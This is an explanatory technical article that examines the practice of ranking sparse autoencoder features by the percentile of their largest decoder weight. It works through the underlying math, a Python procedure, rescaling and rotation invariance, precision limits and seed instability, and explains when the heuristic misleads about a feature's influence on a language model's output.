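# Ranking sparse autoencoder features by decoder weight: how the percentile is computed, how it sorts features, and when it misleads

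## What the decoder-weight ranking claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, using only a few active units from a very large set. Each unit is a feature, and an SAE's features together form its dictionary. Some features have an obvious subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

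Knowing when a feature fires is not enough to know whether it affects what the model writes next. The obvious way to find out is to switch the feature off and compare the outputs, but doing this for every feature takes a lot of compute. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Testing each feature on only 100 prompts would take about 1.6 million extra model runs for this one dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

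Anyone can read an SAE's weights from a file without running the model, and ranking features by decoder weight is a shortcut that relies on this. For each feature, the method takes the largest absolute value in the vector that the feature writes back into the network, converts it to a percentile among all features, and combines the percentile with how strongly the feature fires. The weight part of the calculation needs one pass over the decoder matrix. Whether the ranking picks out the features that matter depends on several assumptions.

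### How an SAE splits up the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, usually called the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* uses the example of GPT-3, whose vector has 12,288 entries, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four features per entry has 49,152 features.

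Take $x$ to be the residual stream at one layer and one token. The encoder computes the activations of all features at once:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a learned vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, the number that tells how strongly it fires on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

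$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each $d_i$ is a decoder vector, a fixed list of numbers the same length as $x$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset. Training penalises both the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and feature activations, so nearly all activations are zero on any given token. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. No feature represents what the reconstruction misses, so a ranking of features leaves it out.

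SAEs can also be trained on activations outside the residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on the 512 neurons in a one-layer model. The decoder vector then has one entry per neuron, but the algebra is the same.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's encoder weights, which *read* from the residual stream and determine whether the feature fires, from its decoder weights, which *write* to the residual stream when it does. A feature can have an interpretable pattern in either set of weights without having one in the other. The decoder-weight ranking uses only the decoder weights, and the encoder weights come in later and indirectly, through the activation.

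What a feature writes on a given token is its contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$. Its length is $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$, the activation times the decoder norm. Both factors count, as a toy residual stream with four entries makes plain:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Largest decoder weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Activation on this token | 0.5 | 6 |
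| Contribution | (0.45, 0.05, 0, 0.05) | (1.8, −1.8, 1.2, 0.6) |
| Length of contribution | 0.46 | 2.88 |

Feature A has three times the top weight, and on this token feature B writes about six times as much.

### Three claims packed into one ranking

The heuristic combines three claims, though people who use it tend to state them as one. Each claim can be wrong while the other two hold.

1. A feature with a larger top decoder weight has more influence on the model's output. The top weight is $m_i = \max_j |d_{ij}|$, the largest absolute entry of the decoder vector.
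2. Turning $m_i$ into a percentile makes it comparable across features. A raw value of 0.31 means little alone; a weight percentile of 97 means that 97% of the live features in the dictionary (those that fire at all) have a smaller top weight.
3. Adding activation strength sorts the features into kinds. A high percentile with strong activation marks a driver, a high percentile with weak activation marks an output-only feature, and a low percentile with weak activation marks a weak feature.

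The percentile adds no evidence about influence. It preserves the order of the top weights but discards the distances between them, so if $m_i$ doesn't track influence, neither does its rank. The three classes also don't cover every feature. In the toy example, feature B has a low top weight and a strong activation and fits none of them, although it writes far more than feature A.

Paying attention to activation has better support. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets out a "Monotonic Importance Heuristic" for SAEs whose decoder vectors all have length 1, so that the length of a feature's contribution equals its activation. A feature firing at a tiny strength $\varepsilon$ can shift the reconstruction loss by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the size of the reconstruction error, and a feature firing strongly can shift it by more.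 But this argument is about how well the SAE rebuilds $x$, while the decoder-weight ranking is about the model's output.

### What counts as influence on the output

Call $F$ the rest of the model, from the SAE's layer up to the logits. The influence of feature $i$ on a given token is the difference that its contribution makes:

$$\Delta_i(x) = F(x) - F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big)$$

Liu and Deng use this same operation as their causal test. They set the activation to zero and hold everything else fixed, which is equivalent to subtracting the feature's contribution once from the residual stream. The result is the feature's ablation effect, which has one entry per vocabulary token. Reducing it to a single number requires choosing a readout, such as the change in one token's logit, the change in its probability, or the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution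 differs from another. A feature's influence on the model's output is then the size of $\Delta_i(x)$ for a stated readout, averaged over a stated set of texts.

The choice of readout matters because contributions add in logits but not in probabilities. Raising the logit of token A by 1 while leaving token B's unchanged multiplies the odds of A against B by $e$, about 2.7. Raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 148. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles its direct effect on the logits and squares the factor by which it multiplies the odds. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) draws a related distinction between the magnitude of a change and the rate at which an intervention flips the model's answer. The rate stops growing once the answer has flipped, so two features can have the same flip rate even if one changes the distribution much more.

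For a small contribution and a single-number readout, the ablation effect breaks into three factors:

$$\Delta_i(x) \approx f_i(x)\;\times\;\lVert d_i\rVert\;\times\;s_i(x)$$

The last factor, $s_i(x)$, is the slope of the readout along the direction of $d_i$, or how much the rest of the model responds to a push in that direction. The heuristic measures $f_i$ and uses $m_i$ as a rough stand-in for $\lVert d_i\rVert$, but it doesn't account for $s_i$. This is probably its most important limitation, because the slope can differ greatly between features that write with equal strength.

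### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect of a contribution is what it does to the logits by passing through the residual stream unchanged to the output matrix. It can also affect the logits indirectly, when later layers compute something from it and write the result back to the stream. $\Delta_i(x)$ measures the total effect, which includes every path.

Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix gives the feature's direct effect on the logits, up to the normalisation that the model applies before that matrix. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does this to list the tokens that each feature promotes. Suppose that in the toy example the output matrix computes some token's logit by adding the first two entries of the residual stream. Feature A then adds 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 to that logit, and feature B adds 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. Feature B makes the larger contribution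 to the residual stream but has no direct effect on this token, because its entries cancel, and the list of top weights does not show this.

An experiment by Liu and Deng shows how much direction can outweigh size. From Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 features per layer whose decoder vectors, multiplied by the output matrix, pointed at a coherent cluster of tokens. They paired each with a feature from the same layer that had a matching norm and fired at the same position but showed no such cluster. They then removed each feature in turn and recorded the change in the logit of the associated token. Across 16 sweeps, removing the token-aligned feature made the bigger difference in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the aligned features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. This measurement favors the aligned features because it uses the token they were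 expected to affect, and the matched features may well have mattered for other tokens. But if size alone determined the effect on a given logit, the two groups would have had about equal effects.

A feature's effects through later layers are harder to read off the weights. Liu and Deng also multiply the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A feature can change which tokens the current position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it. Such a feature can have a precise function but a negligible direct effect on any recognisable token. The further the SAE's layer is from the end of the model, the more layers these indirect effects can pass through, and the less safe it is to assume that the direct path accounts for most of the feature's effect.

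### What a feature could do, and what it does

The top weight $m_i$ is a property of the SAE, so it is the same for every text. Influence, as defined above, depends on the text, since a feature that stays at zero contributes nothing. At most, then, $m_i$ describes potential influence, meaning what one unit of activation would write if the feature fired. Properly measuring potential influence would require steering, which means adding the same multiple of each decoder vector to the residual stream and measuring how the output changes.

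Dead features are the extreme case. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, and found about 2% dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Some of these features may still have large decoder weights, even though they had no influence on the sampled text. The percentile should therefore be computed over live features only.

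*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a tradeoff in measuring connections between features. A measurement on one input can't describe the model as a whole, while an average over many inputs loses the information about what mattered on a particular one. Every method in this area faces some version of this tradeoff. The decoder-weight heuristic is meant to capture both kinds of information by combining a fixed quantity (the percentile) with one that depends on the text (the activation).

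Pairing them helps, but a feature can fire strongly without affecting the output. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, points out that two features can both be active on a prompt and feed entirely different later features, so that only one of them has any causal role in the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) hypothesizes that active features contribute unequally to the output, and that only those with high causal influence are useful for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise separates features that mainly track the input from features that mainly affect the output. This seems close to the division the heuristic is meant to draw, but high activation alone isn't enough to draw it, because a feature that faithfully tracks its input also fires strongly.

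### Why the idea is appealing anyway

The heuristic has a sound algebraic basis. When feature $i$ fires, it changes at least one entry of the residual stream by exactly $f_i(x)\,m_i$ and no entry by more than that. The decoder norm is at least $m_i$, so a large top weight guarantees a write of at least that length per unit of activation. But a small top weight doesn't guarantee a short write, because the norm of a vector with $D$ entries can be up to $\sqrt{D}$ times $m_i$. For GPT-3's 12,288 entries that factor is about 111, so two features with the same top weight could differ a hundredfold in how much they write.

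The deeper appeal probably comes from linear regression, where people are used to reading the size of a coefficient as a sign of importance. The analogy is closer than it may look. Each entry of the reconstruction really is a linear model:

$$\hat{x}_j = b_j + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{ij}$$

Each entry of an SAE's reconstruction is a linear model in which the activations are the inputs and the decoder weights are the coefficients. Comparing coefficients to judge importance requires inputs on a common scale. In a model of house prices, a coefficient of 3,000 per square metre of floor area becomes 3 billion per square kilometre, though floor area matters exactly as much as before. The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the typical spread of its input. Comparing decoder weights without this correction requires activations to have a similar spread across features. Nothing guarantees that,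 because enlarging a feature's decoder vector and shrinking its activation by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs prevent this rescaling by fixing every decoder norm at 1, but then $m_i$ reflects only how much of the decoder vector falls on a single entry, not the vector's length. Even with everything on one scale, the linear model predicts an entry of the residual stream, which still passes through several nonlinear layers before the model predicts the next token.

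Earlier work on ordinary autoencoders also ranked by weight size. *Quick and Robust Feature Selection* (2020) scores each input by the sum of the absolute weights leaving it. *An autoencoder learning method for predicting breast cancer subtypes* scores genes by the size of their rows of weights and keeps the top 3,000. *Modeling Large Sparse Data for Feature Selection*, which deals with hospital admissions of dementia patients, takes the mean absolute weight of each input and subtracts the variance, which lowers the score of an input with one big weight and many tiny ones. A rule based on the single largest weight would rank that input high. All three papers rank the columns of a dataset by the weights going *into* a network, whereas a decoder-weight ranking sorts hidden units by their output weights.

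Work on SAEs has also used the largest decoder weight for another purpose. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* computes the share of a feature's squared decoder weights that falls on its top neuron, to find features that are close to being single neurons. This share measures concentration and involves no claim about influence. About 3.9% of features were close to single neurons, and about 92.1% were spread densely over many neurons.

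No published paper appears to state the decoder-weight percentile rule in this form or test it, though some have tested related methods. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sorting features by mean squared activation, which doesn't involve decoder weights, gives the best reconstruction at every dictionary size it tries. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the decoder matrix alone and partly predicts how hard one has to push a feature to change the model's behaviour, but it relies on the angles between decoder vectors, not their largest entries. These results bear on the percentile rule only to the extent that a feature's top decoder weight correlates with the quantities these papers measure, and there is no general reason to expect that in an SAE with decoder norms fixed at 1.

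## How to compute the largest decoder weight and its percentile

The calculation starts from the SAE's decoder matrix. For one of the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, this matrix contains 16,384 decoder vectors of 2,304 entries each. A laptop can easily find the largest entry of each vector and sort the results. Most of the possible mistakes occur earlier, in reading the file and choosing which features to compare.

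### The procedure

1. Load the decoder as 32-bit numbers and look up how its makers trained it. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the training guide for the SAELens library, notes that an SAE trained with the library and shared on Hugging Face comes with a configuration file listing its settings.
2. Check the orientation. Papers usually write decoder vectors as the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, but SAELens holds them as rows. Taking the maximum along the wrong axis gives 2,304 numbers instead of 16,384.
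3. Check the decoder norms. sjgerstner, in *Norms of decoder weights*, did this for the Gemma Scope transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input) and found every norm within 0.00000024 of 1. If the norms differ from 1, divide each decoder vector by its norm and multiply that feature's activations by the same number.
4. Drop the dead features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the same cut-off as Templeton and colleagues, 10 million tokens without firing. This step requires running the model, unless the SAE's makers have published firing frequencies.
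5. For each live feature, compute the largest decoder weight, $m_i = \max_j |d_{ij}|$.
6. Count how many live features have a smaller $m$, and divide by the number of live features.

With $L$ for the set of live features, the weight percentile is

$$P_i = 100 \times \frac{\#\{k \in L : m_k < m_i\}}{|L|}$$

The lowest feature gets 0, and the highest of 16,384 gets 99.994. Tied features get the same value. In Python:

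```python
W = decoder.astype("float32")
if W.shape[0] != n_features:
    W = W.T                              # one row per feature
norms = np.linalg.norm(W, axis=1)
live = fire_counts > 0                   # over about 10 million tokens
W = W[live] / norms[live, None]          # multiply activations by norms too
m = np.abs(W).max(axis=1)
below = np.searchsorted(np.sort(m), m, side="left")
percentile = 100 * below / len(m)
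```

The norms are a second check on the orientation. If all 16,384 decoder vectors have length 1, their squared entries add up to 16,384, so the 2,304 vectors along the wrong axis have a typical length of about 2.7.

Dropping the dead features in step 4 can change the percentile a lot. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features and 65 are dead, the same proportion as in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. A feature whose largest weight beats those of 28 of the 35 live features has a weight percentile of 80. Leaving in the dead features would raise its percentile to 93 if their largest weights were all smaller than its own, or lower it to 28 if they were all larger.

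Many SAEs also rescale their inputs during training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's activations by one fixed number per site and folds that number back into the SAE's parameters afterwards. This can change the raw $m_i$ but not their percentiles, because it multiplies every feature's largest weight by the same factor. But standardising each entry of the residual stream separately can reorder the features, because it stretches some axes more than others.

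### Why the raw size of a decoder weight is arbitrary

Step 3 deals with the rescaling mentioned earlier. For any positive number $c$, one can replace

$$d_i \to c\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \to \frac{f_i(x)}{c}$$

The two factors cancel in the contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$. With $c = 2$, the top weight $m_i$ doubles and the activation halves, so the contribution stays the same. Choosing a different $c$ for each feature can give the top weights any positive values, and therefore any ranking, without changing the SAE's output.

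This argument needs an encoder that can produce the smaller activation on the same tokens, and whether it can depends on the activation function.

For ReLU it is simple. Dividing the feature's encoder weights and its offset by $c$ divides the encoder's raw output $z$ by $c$, and for positive $c$,

$$\text{ReLU}(z/c) = \text{ReLU}(z)/c$$

JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. It passes $z$ through unchanged above the threshold and outputs zero below it. The rescaling also works here if the threshold is divided by $c$ along with the encoder weights. Otherwise the feature fires on different tokens. For example, with a threshold of 1, a raw output of 1.6 turns the feature on. Halving the encoder weights but not the threshold reduces the raw output to 0.8, which leaves the feature off.

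A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $K = 1$ and two features with unit decoder vectors have activations of 3 and 2. The SAE keeps the first. If you double that feature's decoder vector and halve its encoder weights, its activation falls to 1.5, so the SAE keeps the second feature instead and the reconstruction changes. Rescaling a single feature can therefore change the reconstruction in a plain TopK SAE. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, avoids this by choosing the $K$ features with the largest product of activation and decoder norm. In the example, the first feature's product is still 1.5 × 2 = 3 after rescaling, so the SAE still keeps it.

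The saved file may use a different activation function from the one used in training. He et al. convert their TopK SAEs to JumpReLU after training, and SAELens does the same when it saves a BatchTopK SAE, a variant that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. In both cases, whether a feature fires no longer depends on the other features, and rescaling works as long as you rescale the threshold too.

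### How training deals with the scale

Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty, to keep most of them at zero. Doubling every decoder vector and halving every activation halves this penalty without making the SAE any sparser, so without some constraint the decoder vectors can keep growing for no useful reason. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) gives this dependence on scale as the reason for holding the decoder norms fixed during training.

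Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder norm at 1. Lieberum and colleagues do the same for Gemma Scope by resetting the norms after every training update. They also remove the part of each gradient that would only change a decoder vector's length. A Google employee, replying in the thread about decoder norms, says the constraint prevents activations from shrinking. That explanation fits an L1 penalty better than Gemma Scope's penalty, which counts active features regardless of how strongly they fire. In Gemma Scope, the constraint seems mainly to pick one scale out of many equivalent ones.

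The other common solution is to weight the penalty by the decoder norm:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Templeton and colleagues train their SAEs this way. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, since multiplying $d_i$ by $c$ and dividing $f_i$ by $c$ leaves it unchanged. Inflating the decoder in this way doesn't reduce the loss, so the norms don't need to be constrained. But for the same reason, the loss doesn't determine the norms. Two SAEs with the same loss and reconstructions can have different decoder norms, depending on their initialisation and the path of optimisation.

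The raw $m_i$ from such an SAE depends on both the shape and the length of the decoder vector, and the length has no meaning of its own. Templeton et al. avoid this problem by treating the decoder vector divided by its norm as the feature's direction, and the activation times the norm as its activation. He et al. rewrite their SAEs in this form before releasing them, multiplying each feature's encoder weights and offset by the old decoder norm. Step 3 of the procedure does the same for SAE files that were not released in this form.

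In the earlier toy example, feature A's top weight was three times feature B's. Their decoder norms are 0.91 and 0.48, so after normalisation the top weights are 0.99 and 0.63, a ratio of less than 1.6. The activations change from 0.5 and 6 to 0.46 and 2.88, which are the lengths of the two features' contributions.

A new SAE's decoder vectors may not have unit norm. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a decoder-norm target of 4 for dictionaries of about 16,000 features and 0.5 for dictionaries of about 524,000. If the trained norms match these targets and a decoder vector has the same direction in both sizes, its largest weight is eight times as large in the smaller dictionary.

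Training bugs can also affect decoder norms. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that its code removed the gradients along each decoder vector but, because of a bug, never reset the norms to 1. The norms ended up containing "some real signal", and Nanda warns that this may have affected other results.

### With unit vectors, the top weight measures concentration

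Once every decoder vector has length 1, $m_i$ measures only how much of the vector lies along a single entry of the residual stream. Its square, $m_i^2$, is the largest entry's share of the vector's squared length.

The largest possible value is 1, for a vector with one non-zero entry. The smallest is $1/\sqrt{d}$, for a vector whose $d$ entries all have the same absolute value. With $d = 2{,}304$, that is 1/48, or 0.021. A vector spread evenly over 4 entries has a top weight of 0.5, and one spread evenly over 100 entries has a top weight of 0.1. All of these vectors have a norm of 1, so their outputs have the same norm per unit of activation.

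If a decoder vector is a random unit vector with 2,304 entries, its largest weight, ignoring sign, should be about 0.076, which accounts for only 0.6% of the squared length. The entries of such a vector behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/48. The largest of 2,304 such draws, ignoring signs, is on average about 3.65 standard deviations from zero, and 3.65/48 is about 0.076. The familiar approximation $\sqrt{2\ln d}/\sqrt{d}$ gives 0.082, which is a bit too high at this width.

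A top weight of 0.5 would be far outside this range and would reflect a real property of the vector's shape. That shape is evidence about the feature's effect on the output only if the axes themselves have meaning in the model.

### Rotating the residual stream

Consider two decoder vectors in a residual stream with four entries:

$$u = (1, 0, 0, 0), \qquad v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$$

Both have length 1, but $u$ has a top weight of 1, the maximum, and $v$ has one of 0.5, the minimum for four entries. Now take this matrix, which is half of what mathematicians call a Hadamard matrix:

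$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$Q$ is orthogonal, so multiplying by it preserves all lengths and angles. This is equivalent to describing the same space with different axes (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Since $Qu = v$ and $Qv = u$, the vector that ranked first now ranks last.

This would be a mere curiosity if a language model's own axes were special. In many models the architecture gives them no special role. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the residual stream of a certain kind of transformer by any orthogonal matrix and get the same outputs, if one adjusts the weights to match. The proof follows the vector through the network:

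1. Multiply the embedding of every token by $Q$, so that the residual stream starts as $Qx$ instead of $x$.
2. Before each layer reads the stream, a step called RMSNorm divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so normalising $Qx$ gives $Q$ times the normalised $x$.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$, the inverse of $Q$. The two cancel, and each layer computes what it computed before.
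4. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, so that each layer's output arrives in the rotated coordinates.
5. Multiply the output matrix by $Q^\top$ too. The logits are the same as in the original model.

We can apply the same rotation to an SAE. Its decoder vectors become $Qd_i$, and its encoder weights pick up a $Q^\top$ that cancels the rotation. The feature activations, decoder norms, reconstruction error and ablation effects all stay the same, but the individual decoder entries change, and so do $m_i$ and the percentiles. Since $m_i$ and the percentiles can change while the model's behaviour and each feature's effect on it stay fixed, they can't measure that effect. At best, they correlate with it in the coordinates that training happened to produce.

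The result's conditions rule out some well-known models. RMSNorm usually includes a learned scale for each entry, which treats the axes differently. If the normalisation comes right before a layer that takes the stream as input, one can multiply these scales into the layer's input matrix, and the remaining normalisation treats all axes alike. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to prepare models for storage in 4-bit numbers, assumes this "pre-norm" design.

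Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. The matrix $Q$ above sends (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0), so applying it directly to a LayerNorm model would change the outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The model then needs only RMSNorm and can be rotated without changing its outputs.

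The largest weight doesn't show whether LayerNorm will remove a feature's contribution. A feature with decoder vector $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ adds the same amount to every entry, which LayerNorm then subtracts, so the feature has no effect on any later layer. A feature with decoder vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) has the same largest weight, but LayerNorm subtracts none of its contribution because its entries average to zero.

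Gemma 2, the model family that Gemma Scope's autoencoders are trained on, does not meet the pre-norm condition. The *Gemma 2* (2024) report describes an RMSNorm on both the input and the output of each attention and feedforward layer, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the attention output norm, which has its own learned scales. These scales are applied just before the result is added to the residual stream. They can't be multiplied into the layer's output matrix because the normalisation happens between the two. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating the weights of a model with this design does not preserve its function.

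So Gemma 2's architecture does depend on the choice of axes, but this does little to justify using the top weight as a measure of influence. Describing the residual stream in rotated coordinates still changes a feature's top weight without changing its effect on the output, although the learned scales become a full matrix, which the standard architecture has no place for. The extra scales do make it more plausible that some axes differ systematically from others in ways that a feature's effect could depend on. Training can also produce such differences in models that meet all the conditions, and outlier dimensions are the best-known example.

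### Where single axes do mean something

An SAE trained on the neurons inside an MLP layer is different, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations before that step gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so each neuron is a real unit of the model's computation. A decoder vector with a top weight near 1 describes a feature that is almost the same as one neuron.

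Nanda's replication looked at this case, with 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. Among features that fired on at least one token in 10,000, about 92% were spread over many neurons. The rarer features, which made up about 60% of the dictionary, were excluded. A feature counted as close to a single neuron if its top neuron accounted for more than 35% of the sum of its squared decoder weights and the next nine accounted for less than 10%. For a unit decoder vector, the 35% cut-off corresponds to a top weight of 0.59.

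Nanda also computed the kurtosis of each decoder vector, a statistic that grows when a few entries are far larger than the rest. Random vectors with normally distributed entries have an excess kurtosis close to zero. Almost all of the features had a clearly higher value, with a tail up to about 1,700, so most features were neither single neurons nor random mixtures of neurons. These figures come from one small model and an SAE with the norm bug described above, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to current SAEs.

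Even on neurons, a large decoder weight doesn't guarantee an effect. The model in Nanda's replication maps 2,048 neurons to a 512-dimensional residual stream, so three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space affect nothing later in the model. Nanda found that a significant part of each decoder vector lay in this unused space.

An SAE labeled "MLP" may not have neurons as its axes. Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs reconstruct the layer's output after its final RMSNorm, where the entries correspond to axes of the residual stream. Its attention SAEs reconstruct the concatenated outputs of all attention heads, before the next matrix mixes them. Each block of entries belongs to one head, which is meaningful, but the axes within a block are arbitrary because the next matrix can be changed to undo any rotation of them. For the attention SAEs, the share of a decoder vector's squared length in each head's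 block would be a more sensible measure than its largest entry.

Single entries are also meaningful when a decoder writes directly to output variables. If an SAE's target were the model's logits, $d_{ij}$ would be the change in token $j$'s logit per unit of activation, and the largest entry would correspond to the token whose logit the feature changes most. Multiplying a residual-stream decoder vector by the output matrix produces a similar list of per-token effects, which doesn't change if the stream's basis is rotated.

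### What the percentile hides

Suppose that one has the right norms and accepts the axes. Turning $m_i$ into a percentile then makes small differences look large. Random unit vectors again make a useful baseline. With 2,304 entries, theory gives the following top weights:

| Weight percentile | Top weight of a random unit vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 |
| 25 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 0.075 |
| 75 | 0.080 |
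| 90 | 0.085 |
| 99 | 0.096 |

A random vector at the 90th percentile has a top weight only 13% larger than one at the median. Calling the first "high" and the second "average" would treat a chance difference as meaningful. The vectors in a real dictionary aren't random, and their top weights may well be more spread out. A histogram of $m_i$ with the chance level of 0.076 marked on it will show whether they are. If most features fall in a narrow hump around that value, their percentiles carry almost no information, and only the features to the right of the hump stand out.

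Numerical precision becomes a problem in a hump like this. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only about 44 values between 0.067 and 0.088, a range that contains 90% of the top weights in the random case. With 16,384 features, over 300 would share each value on average. Converting a bfloat16 file to 32-bit numbers doesn't restore the lost digits.

The percentile can also hide large gaps. If 1% of a dictionary has top weights above 0.3, a feature at 0.31 and one at 0.95 are both in the 99th percentile, although the first has about 10% of its squared length on one axis and the second about 90%. Reporting $m_i$ next to the percentile shows the difference and takes no extra computation.

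A percentile also depends on the comparison set. A feature at the 95th percentile in one dictionary and a feature at the 95th in another share only their rank. One dictionary might consist of tightly clustered vectors while the other contains hundreds of features aligned with single axes. The same is true of two layers of one model. Raw top weights aren't comparable between models either, because the chance level falls as the residual stream gets wider. For the 4,096 entries of Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 0.059. A top weight of 0.07 would be at about the 17th percentile among random vectors of Gemma-2-2B's width and at about the 97th among those of Llama's width. For a question about a particular prompt, the relevant comparison may be with the few hundred features active on it, and a feature from the dictionary's top tenth could still rank last among them.

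A cut-off at the 90th percentile always selects the top tenth of the features, whether or not that many are unusual. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is 1,638, far too many to inspect by hand. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the top tenth of the live features would be about 1.2 million.

### A different seed gives a different dictionary

Retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random seed changes the comparison set, because the SAE starts from different weights and learns a partly different set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

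Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more reproducible. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The much smaller dictionary and the different model may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

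Features that don't reappear seem to matter less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, unstable features, which returned in at most 5% of runs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, but switching off the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. The weight percentile counts stable and unstable features equally, so an unstable feature can raise or lower the percentiles of other features.

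Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the instability. Each run's unstable features, taken together, span much the same lower-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, but the SAE picks different directions within it each time. This is close to the rotation problem, since choosing new directions within the same subspace can change every top weight $m_i$.

Neither study measured how top weights change between seeds, but matched features can have different values of $m_i$. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, about half of a unit vector's squared length is perpendicular to its match. If all of it fell on one axis, a feature with a top weight of 0.08 could have a counterpart with a top weight of about 0.7. Even at a similarity of 0.95, the counterpart's top weight could reach about 0.3. These are worst cases, and typical differences are probably much smaller.

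To check how stable a feature's percentile is, one can train a second SAE with a new seed, find the closest decoder vector, and compare the two percentiles. For Gemma Scope, a weaker check requires no training. Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for each site and layer, trained to different levels of sparsity, so one can look for the same feature in another SAE of similar sparsity.

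## How to read decoder weights through the model's output matrix

Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix gives one projected weight per token, which measures how much one unit of the feature's activation changes that token's logit along the direct path. Interpretability researchers call this kind of reading the logit lens. Unlike the feature's largest decoder weight, the projected weights don't depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream.

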